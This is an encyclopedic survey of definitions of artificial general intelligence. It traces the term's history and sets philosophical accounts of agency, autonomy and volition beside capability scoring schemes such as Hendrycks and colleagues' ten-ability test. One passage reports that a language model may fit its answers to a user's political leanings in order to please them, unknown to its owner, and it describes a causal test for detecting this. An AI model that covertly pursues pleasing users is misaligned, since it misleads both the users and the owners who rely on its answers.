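# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the place of agency in them

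## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, rather than a program that does one job, such as playing chess. People who use the term disagree about most other requirements, including whether such a system must pursue goals or work without supervision. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test. Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who had worked toward AGI long before the goal became popular, said in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published the same month, that current systems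 still fall short.

### Strong AI and human-level AI

The goal of building AI that performs at a human level is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) wrote that this goal inspired artificial intelligence from the beginning, and he thought it had drawn most researchers into the field during its first sixty years. People called it "human-level AI" or, more confusingly, "strong AI".

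The confusion arises because "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used it for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, which he did not dispute. To refute strong AI, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape alone. He gets so good at following the rules that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

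Philosophers still argue over whether this works. Searle's thesis, unlike the question of generality in AGI, has nothing to do with how many kinds of task a program can do. His main example was software by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man who storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger. Supporters of strong AI claimed that even this software understood the stories, which would mean that a very narrow program could be strong AI. If Searle was right, a program that could do every office job might still not qualify.

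Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used "strong AI" for something close to broad human-level ability. Goertzel disliked this, partly because it clashed with Searle's use of the term and partly because it implied that every existing program was "weak", which was an odd word for the chess computer Deep Blue.

### From a paper on war to a book title

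The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each make a military standoff unstable. He described AGI systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind.

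Gubrud added that the systems could copy the brain's design but did not have to, and that they did not need to be conscious or have any ability their job did not call for. What mattered was whether a machine could replace a human brain in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, fault the definition for focusing on brain-like processes because it refers to the brain's complexity. This seems a little unfair, since Gubrud said the systems did not have to copy the brain. Later accounts have also given less attention to the military setting. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military".

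In Gubrud's account, people slow an arms race down because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A fully automated war machine could be "ordered into action without delay or resistance". So Gubrud's AGI can do a whole job with no person involved, but it need not have any preference about which job it does. Its obedience is a large part of what worried him.

Gubrud used the phrase only in passing. Its spread began with a different group of people, who did not know his paper. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build broadly capable machines, in 2001 according to Burnell and colleagues, or "2002 or so" according to Goertzel. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would annoy people because narrow AI is real AI too, as he put it in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with MIRI, an AI safety institute.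 He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz and took it because he had nothing better. He has since criticized all three words, saying that "artificial" suggests a mere tool, that no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

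Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (dated 2007, but released by Springer in November 2006) gave the phrase to a small and rather embattled community. Most AI researchers at the time worked on what the editors called narrow AI, programs for specific tasks such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars. The editors considered calling the alternative "Human-Level Intelligence" but rejected the name, arguing that people's abilities are so uneven that it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine that does not work like a person. In their introductory chapter, they give the example that most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

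### The self-control that went missing

In the book's preface, the editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, define an AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it at its creation. They put another requirement ahead of these, that the system have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Their introductory chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and describes software that runs itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

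They seem to have meant it, because they judged other people's projects by it. Pennachin and Goertzel granted that SOAR, Allen Newell's attempt at a unified model of human thinking, was not a total failure, but complained that it lacked "real autonomy or self-understanding" and called it a disembodied problem-solving tool. They made a similar complaint about Cyc, Doug Lenat's enormous hand-typed database of common sense, saying that its developers had no systematic program for building an autonomous, creative intelligence.

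But the same chapter also describes a version of AGI without any of this. Drawing on psychology, it lists five abilities a machine would need to roughly match human general intelligence: solving problems without being restricted to one domain, solving some kinds especially efficiently, using general and specialized skills together, learning from its surroundings and from teachers, and getting better at new kinds of problems with experience. The list does not include self-control. Peter Voss, another contributor to the term's founding book, defined intelligence differently in *Essentials of general intelligence*, as an entity's ability to achieve goals.

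The version without self-control caught on. In 2012, Wang and Goertzel's *What Is the Matter Here?*, the introduction to a later volume, described AGI as research that treats intelligence as a "general-purpose capability" which carries over to fundamentally new areas. This description does not mention autonomy. But it is as rough as the 2007 one, and Goertzel co-wrote both, so the change may be one of emphasis rather than doctrine. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, later left autonomy out deliberately, because they hold that a developer could build an AGI and choose not to let it operate autonomously. By contrast, OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outdo humans at most economically valuable work.

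The two DeepMind papers treat self-understanding differently from autonomy. Both keep it as metacognition, the monitoring and directing of one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues count metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a human for help, as prerequisites for generality. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition among ten mental faculties they want to test, alongside "executive functions" such as planning and inhibition, which support goal-directed behavior. Both papers present as abilities to be scored what Goertzel and Pennachin described as the character of a system.

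### What anyone defining AGI has to decide

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts, from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game to a 2023 essay about chatbots. A few decisions account for most of the differences between them.

1. Which tasks count? Gubrud chose the work of industry and armies. OpenAI's charter has economically valuable work, which is at least measurable, though Morris and colleagues doubt that it captures abilities such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. Legg's own later phrase, the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, is wider and vaguer.

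2. Which humans are the yardstick? Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so that a machine's English prose competes with that of literate, fluent speakers. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The choice can reverse a verdict. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a program that drafts mediocre ones might beat most of a general sample and lose to nearly every contract lawyer.

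3. Do physical tasks count? The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed, as one of five tests, that an AGI should be able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which takes a robot body. Most definitions leave bodies out. Morris and colleagues regard physical skill as a bonus that makes a system more general, and do not require it.

4. Does it matter how the system works, or only what it does? For Searle everything hung on what happens inside. Morris and colleagues look only at results, so an AGI in their sense need not be conscious or think as people do. Part of their reason is practical: scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious.

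5. Is it enough that the system could do the work, or must it actually be doing it? If AGI means a machine that *has* replaced a certain share of human labor, then a law against using it would prevent it from being AGI, which is strange. If AGI means a machine that *could* replace that labor, a test will do. But tests can flatter. Morris and colleagues give the example of the image generator DALL-E 2, whose best pictures were better than most people can draw, while ordinary users struggled to write the prompts that would produce them.

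6. Must the system act on its own? Imagine a machine that answers any question as well as the best expert and does nothing between questions. It would meet many capability-based definitions and fail the one in the 2007 preface. The phrase "on its own" is also slippery, since it can refer to pursuing a goal that somebody else set, to working unsupervised, or to choosing one's own goals.

These decisions affect one another. For example, defining AGI by what a system could do settles part of the last question. Under that definition, an owner's insistence on approving every step can't disqualify a capable system, because it concerns only how the owner uses the system. The definition could still require the *ability* to work without approval, and someone would then have to test for it.

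### Capability, performance and generality

Three terms recur in almost every definition. *Capability* is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it that way. It differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. A translation program that translates Portuguese in tests has that capability even if its seller offers only French.

Capability is hard to measure because a modern AI system consists of a model and the software around it. The AGI Society's review describes how the nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools.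 They accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends partly on the software and tools it is given, which is awkward because people don't usually say that a calculator makes someone more intelligent.

*Performance* is how well a system does a task, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. A calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, so Musser calls it superhuman but narrow. (Morris and colleagues do not count calculators as AI.) By contrast, early chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text, would attempt an essay, a translation, a piece of code or a legal question, but did many of these badly.

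The words "a given performance" matter in that definition because nobody can say how general a system is without first deciding how well it must perform. An early chatbot was extremely general by a low standard, but general over very little at the level of a competent professional. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGIs because of the range of things they could do without specific training. Morris and colleagues accepted that the same generation of models had this range, but objected that a model which writes code and does mathematics unreliably has not reached the performance that the term AGI should require.

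## Three meanings of agency: pursuing goals, working unsupervised, choosing one's own goals

A system can act "on its own" in three senses, which are easier to discuss under separate names. *Agency* is acting on an environment in pursuit of a goal, whoever set the goal. *Autonomy* is operating without human involvement. It comes in degrees and depends partly on how people deploy a system, so the same program can be more autonomous in one deployment than in another. *Volition* is forming or endorsing one's own goals rather than pursuing assigned ones.

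A coding agent, meaning an AI model that can edit files and run commands, shows how these differ. Suppose a company gives one a list of bugs to fix and has an engineer approve every command. The agent has agency because it pursues a goal, but it has very little autonomy. If the engineer then switches off the approvals and leaves it to work overnight unsupervised, its autonomy increases greatly, although the model is the same. It still has no apparent volition. It may set intermediate goals, such as writing a test before attempting a repair, but these serve the list, and it would presumably have worked just as hard on a different list.

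Volition doesn't guarantee autonomy either. A trainee surgeon may have chosen medicine against her family's wishes and still operate under a supervisor who can stop her at any moment. A system can even have autonomy of a sort without agency. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, gives the example of a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. The robot moves without anyone's help, but it has no goal.

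The words "agency" and "autonomy" mean different things in different fields. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and sees a tension between this usage and what philosophers mean by the word. In theoretical biology, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, use "autonomy" for an organism's regeneration of the internal constraints that keep it going, so a warehouse robot that ran unattended for ten years would not be autonomous in their sense.

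### Acting for a reason

According to Markus Schlosser's entry *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view in philosophy is that a being has agency if it can act intentionally. This view owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Unintended effects can still be part of what an agent does. If you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is something you did, because you turned on the light on purpose.

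Acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason, as when you flip a switch because you want to see and believe that the switch will help. Davidson added a causal theory, now the standard one, on which the wants, beliefs or intentions that make sense of an action must also cause it in the right way. The last condition rules out cases like that of his climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and intends to let go. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His mental state caused the movement he intended, but he did not act. The theory's most persistent problem has been to say in general what "the right way" is.

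It is unclear whether an AI system has wants and beliefs at all. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists about mental states, so to count as an agent, a machine would need the right internal states with the right content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it far from obvious that any machine has them. Davidson thought that only humans had such states because having them required linguistic competence. That criterion has become harder to apply since 1982, when no machine could hold a conversation.

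### Accounts that need no mental states

The standard view also seems too strict for simple organisms, which seem to do things without anything like an intention. Several philosophers and scientists have therefore tried to define agency, or something close to it, without first settling what goes on in a mind.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposed a test for whether an object has beliefs, based on prediction. People can predict an object's behavior from physics, or from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. They can also take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act to further those wants. For Dennett, an object is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of its behavior, and being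 a believer involves nothing more.

A chess computer passes the test because its opponent can predict its moves by assuming it wants to win. For example, the opponent can expect it to leave a knight alone when taking it would lose a rook. A thermostat also passes, though Dennett considered it nearly the most degenerate case worth discussing. The lectern in his lecture room fails, because crediting it with a desire to remain at the center of the civilized world predicts only that it will stay put, which everyone already knew.

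Dennett argued that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact, so agency is not purely subjective. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they did not also notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

The reply *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore connects facts that would otherwise look unrelated. A thermostat hardly meets this condition, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

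Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to discuss the good and harm that software does without first deciding whether software has mental states. They gave three guidelines for agenthood:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

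Their "autonomy" is a much weaker condition than the absence of human involvement, since a ticking clock meets it by changing state without a stimulus. All three guidelines apply at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. A program that improves at tic-tac-toe with practice counts as adaptable for an observer who sees only its moves, because its rules of play keep changing. An observer who reads the code may find one fixed rule for updating a table of numbers, and so no adaptability.

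Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), thought that whether a system is an agent should not depend on an observer's choices. They require an agent to define its own individuality, be the active source of what it does, and act according to its own norms. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. A person's Parkinson's tremors meet the first two but not the third, because they don't follow any norm the person has. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual with a norm to satisfy, staying at a livable temperature, but it fails the second condition because the mother does the warming.

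On this definition, an agent is a network of processes that would each run down if cut off from the rest. The network needs certain conditions in its surroundings, and it adjusts how it interacts with those surroundings in ways that help keep some of its processes going. Such a network would satisfy all three conditions for agency. Its norms come from the risk of running down. A bacterium that swims the wrong way fails by a standard set by its own need to survive, whereas a robot that drops a box fails by its owner's standard.

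Barandiaran and colleagues' account excludes present-day software because such software has no stake in its own continuation, not because it is made of silicon. They describe life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow that the interdependent processes might be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that their conditions do not mention being alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, takes the account to require metabolic self-maintenance and concludes that artificial systems lack even minimal agency.

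### Looking for agents by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. This definition is testable in principle. Under it, a company that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

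In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, against 0.30 for left. If *q* changes to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start choosing left once it has learned of the change over repeated trials. It should also choose left if *q* returns to 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that *p* drops to 0.25, because a mouse that aims left will then usually slide right.

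An experimenter can also work in reverse, looking for decisions and goals in a system where nobody has labeled them. She changes how parts of the system's environment affect one another and checks whether its rule for choosing changes. To distinguish the system's goals from its means, she stops the means from affecting anything else. For example, if a mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, the mouse has no reason to adapt when its steps move it differently, but it would still care about the cheese.

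Kenton and colleagues do not count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) the same way. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not.

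Today's coding agents make this harder to apply. If a command that used to run the tests starts deleting files, an agent that notices will probably stop using it, even though nobody has retrained the model. One could equally call this a new policy or the same fixed policy receiving a new input.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like this are unavoidable. They start from conditions much like those in *Defining Agency*, divided into four, and maintain that each depends on a commitment the observer brings along:

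1. An agent needs a boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
2. It must be the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables the modeler put in, as Kenton and colleagues themselves acknowledge. A common design in which one component chooses actions and another scores them comes out as two agents in a detailed model and as one in a coarser model.
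3. It must have a goal. But any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling these out as meaningless takes a further principle, and Dennett's appeal to useful prediction is one such principle.
4. It must adapt, meaning that its inputs must change its outputs in a way that counts. A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule does.

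Abel and colleagues call a set of these four commitments a reference frame, and conclude that a system's agency can be measured only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical so far, and they neither formally define a frame nor give a proof. Judgments about agency may still be useful, since speed also depends on a reference frame and police can still enforce speed limits. But everyone on the road agrees to measure speed relative to the ground, and there is no such agreement about agency. The paper does not settle how to choose a frame or whether intelligence requires agency.

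### Endorsing one's own motives

None of the accounts so far requires a system to have any opinion about its goals. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that having such opinions separates persons from other agents. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. The second want is a second-order desire, since its object is another desire. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to move you a "second-order volition". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone who wants to be moved by a desire identifies with it.

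Other philosophers have disagreed about what this adds. David Velleman thought Frankfurt's cases revealed a flaw in the standard theory, because a person can disown any of the ordinary motives that cause her behavior, so those motives aren't enough to make the behavior something she does. He looked for a motive nobody could disown, and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman thought long-term policies about which desires to count as reasons could serve the same purpose. Alfred Mele answered that someone who fails to identify with her motive still acts, only in a defective way, and that the standard theory was never meant to describe the more refined kinds of human agency. If Mele is right, agency doesn't require volition, though volition adds to it.

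"Choosing one's own goals" can also mean either endorsing a goal, which is the subject of Frankfurt's account, or originating one, and each can occur without the other. A person can endorse a goal that somebody else gave her, as many people do with the religion they grew up in. A system might arrive at a goal that its designers never intended, without any attitude toward having it.

Some arguments about whether AI systems have "agency" depend on whether the systems have volition. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency or autonomy, partly because the systems operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. An engineer could accept that and still say her agent worked autonomously all night, meaning that it worked without supervision.

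### Agency as a profile

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a single property. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends thinking in terms of several dimensions, each more or less developed, in place of one canonical definition. Dung works out a version with five:

- *Goal-directedness* is, at a minimum, seeking out certain states and maintaining them when something interferes. Its higher form involves working out the expected value of possible actions from their likely outcomes.
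- *Autonomy* is functioning without someone else's intervention. It starts with being able to set oneself in motion, and a high degree requires learning from the world and developing goals that the designer did not build in.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without a person carrying out the action.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over a long stretch of time.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, which may take the ability to reflect on those reasons and approve or reject them.

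Dung's "intentionality" and the higher grade of his "autonomy" thus both include some of what this section has called volition. He regards goal-directedness as basic. The random robot may be independent in a strict sense, but he does not count it as an agent because it has no goal. The other four dimensions can vary separately. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have very little efficacy but score high on all the other dimensions.

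On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so it often makes no sense to ask which of two systems has more. A thermostat starts the boiler without being prompted, whereas Dung describes ChatGPT as inactive until someone enters a prompt. But a language model may be far better than a thermostat at planning and at reasoning about its reasons, so neither has more agency overall.

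### Five cases

The following table applies these accounts to five cases. The oracle only answers questions, and the coding agent works overnight on an assigned job. Dennett judged thermostats and chess computers, Kenton and colleagues judged thermostats, and Dung judged chess engines and ChatGPT. Most of the other verdicts apply a definition to a case its source did not discuss, and a few are arguable.

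| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Oracle | Overnight coding agent | Employee following orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: acting toward a goal, whoever set it | Barely | Yes, on the board | Borderline, since it only answers | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human involvement | High, at one tiny task | High in a match, low as an adviser | Low | High until morning | Depends on the boss |
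| Volition, in Frankfurt's sense | No | No | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, though perhaps not toward this order |
| Standard account: intentional action | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Dennett | Yes, a degenerate case | Yes | Yes, if goals help predict its answers | Yes | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders | No | Only if it learns | No, if it is idle between questions | Depends on the level of abstraction | Yes |
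| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, but yes with its designers | No, if its policy is frozen | Only if it adapts to what its answers cause | Yes, if adapting during the job counts | Yes |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Dung | Minimal goal, no planning | Has goals and looks ahead, little efficacy | Little autonomy or efficacy | Goals, autonomy and planning, but acts only on computers | High on all five |

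The employee is an agent on nearly every account, even though she follows orders, because someone who files a report when her manager tells her to is acting for a reason. Having a task chosen by somebody else is therefore not enough to rule out agency, though it is a common reason for denying that the coding agent has it. If it were enough, most paid work would not be action. The employee does differ from the coding agent in volition, since she took the job, could refuse the order or quit, and has goals of her own outside work. For Barandiaran and colleagues, she also differs in that she has to stay alive.

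The accounts also disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, but this matters little for AGI because nobody thinks thermostats are intelligent. The oracle matters more because it could be extremely intelligent. If it does nothing between questions, it fails Floridi and Sanders's guideline that an agent can change state without a stimulus. Yet Floridi has since called systems like ChatGPT "intelligence-free" agents. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* doubts that they are agents and denies that they lack intelligence.

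The older definitions of AGI use different meanings of agency. Gubrud's automated war machines had agency and autonomy but no volition. Goertzel and Pennachin's software, with worries and feelings of its own, comes much closer to volition. OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems" fall under autonomy. So if one person says that an AGI must have agency, and another replies that a machine with its own goals would be a disaster, they may not disagree, because the first may only want a system that can finish a job.

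Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions, because it concerns facts about particular systems. For example, the oracle is not an agent on the causal test if it gives the same answer whatever the answer will cause. But *Agency from a causal perspective* describes a language model that fits its answers to the user's political leanings and might therefore have the goal of pleasing the user. A system sold as an oracle could have such a goal without its owner knowing. To find out, the owner could change what the answers lead to, make sure the system can learn about the change, and see whether its answers change too.

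## Definitions by general capability alone

Many definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do, not its goals or supervision. Legg's phrase, the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, is about the shortest. "Cognitive" excludes physical work, and "people" sets the standard at ordinary humans rather than experts. "Typically" is vaguer. Almost everyone can write a letter of complaint, but few people write a good one, and the definition doesn't specify whose letter the machine has to match.

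### From minimal to full AGI

Legg has since made this phrase the lowest level of a scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the mental work most people ordinarily do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can achieve, including rare feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds full AGI.

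Full AGI requires much more than minimal AGI. A minimal AGI doesn't have to be able to compose a symphony, because most people never will. A full AGI would have to cover the whole range of human abilities, which no single person does. It would therefore be more versatile than anyone who has ever lived, even if it never beat a specialist at her own specialty.

Legg also proposes a test. The system has to pass a large suite of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of it spend months looking for weak points. If they find none, it counts as AGI. The search matters because a developer can train a system for any fixed list of tasks. But the verdict depends on how skillfully people search, and failing to find a weak point in months doesn't prove that none exists. Read strictly, the test is also harsh, since a system that could run a company would fail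 if it could not read an analog clock.

The Decoder's summary uses the word "agent", but this test would not tell an agent from an oracle, because the examiners supply every task.

### Generality as enough

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a much lower bar in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that generality is the key property of AGI and that models such as ChatGPT and Claude already had it. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could follow loops and conditional instructions. Similarly, they thought the models were the first AGIs despite their invented court cases and arithmetic mistakes.

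They found five kinds of generality in the models: topics, tasks, modalities (such as text, images and sound), languages, and "instructability", their term for the ability to pick up a task from a prompt. Most of their argument depends on instructability. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers trained it for, while a language model can attempt a task its designers never thought of, such as finding "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, like "give" and "take".

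"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" limits its claim that frontier language models are competent to information tasks that humans can do, that can be put and answered in ordinary language, and that have quantifiable performance. This excludes many abilities, such as recognizing a friend by her walk. Even within those limits, the claim is somewhat at odds with the models' arithmetic mistakes.

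They also held that there is a break between narrow and general intelligence, but that general intelligence itself is continuous. For example, small models get every sum of five-digit numbers wrong and large ones get most of them right. This looks like a sudden leap, but the improvement is gradual if the test includes shorter sums and gives partial credit. Both claims can be true if general systems differ from narrow ones in how they come to do a task, by instruction rather than special training, and differ from each other only in how well they do it. But then a model that attempted everything and failed at most of it would be an AGI. Morris and colleagues avoid this result by also requiring a level of performance.

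Gary Marcus replied within about a week with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which placed the claim in a long line of breathless predictions going back to a 1960s hope of solving computer vision in a summer. Two years later, he and 32 co-authors published a definition that gives each system a score out of 100, so nobody has to choose between "already here" and "not yet".

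### Ten abilities at ten percent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, they borrowed from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many different tests and treating each group of scores that rise and fall together as an ability. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has sixteen broad abilities, including smell and touch. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and formed their ten abilities from the rest.

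Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total. The table gives one kind of test item for each and the October 2025 scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (released in 2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a test item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread? | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
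| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, probability or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4% | 4% |
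| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two spoken nonsense words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The totals are plain sums. GPT-4 gets 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27, and GPT-5 gets 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. Of GPT-5's 30-point lead, 10 points come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and another 13 come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

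The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every tested area, and that a college degree would not be enough to reach it. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or art history, and a deaf graduate would lose most of the points for auditory processing regardless of her intelligence.

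Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples, and leave the grader to decide whether a system can do it, using the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed set of questions, it is harder for a company to train a model on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two graders can also reach different totals for the same model. The scoring is coarse, too. Planning, for instance, is worth 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and a model gets either the whole point or nothing.

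### What the total hides

Adding up ten equally weighted scores treats each ability as equally valuable regardless of the others. GPT-5's zero in long-term memory storage shows why this is doubtful. The items in that category include recalling the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before and applying a balance-sheet format discussed earlier in the week. A person who could do none of this would be very hard to employ, yet the zero lowers GPT-5's total no more than a zero in auditory processing would.

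Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that a total score can hide a serious weakness. They describe a hypothetical system that scores 90% overall but 0% in memory storage, say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits the whole. If this comparison is right, a sum is a questionable way to rate a mind, because it lets high scores offset a low one.

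They also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, which they call "capability contortion". For example, a developer can paste an entire codebase into a model's working memory every time, so that the model appears to remember it. This takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Web search can similarly hide a model's errors in recalling facts.

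Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the two models so that a weakness would count for more. He replaced the ordinary average with a family of averages that depend on a number *p*:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

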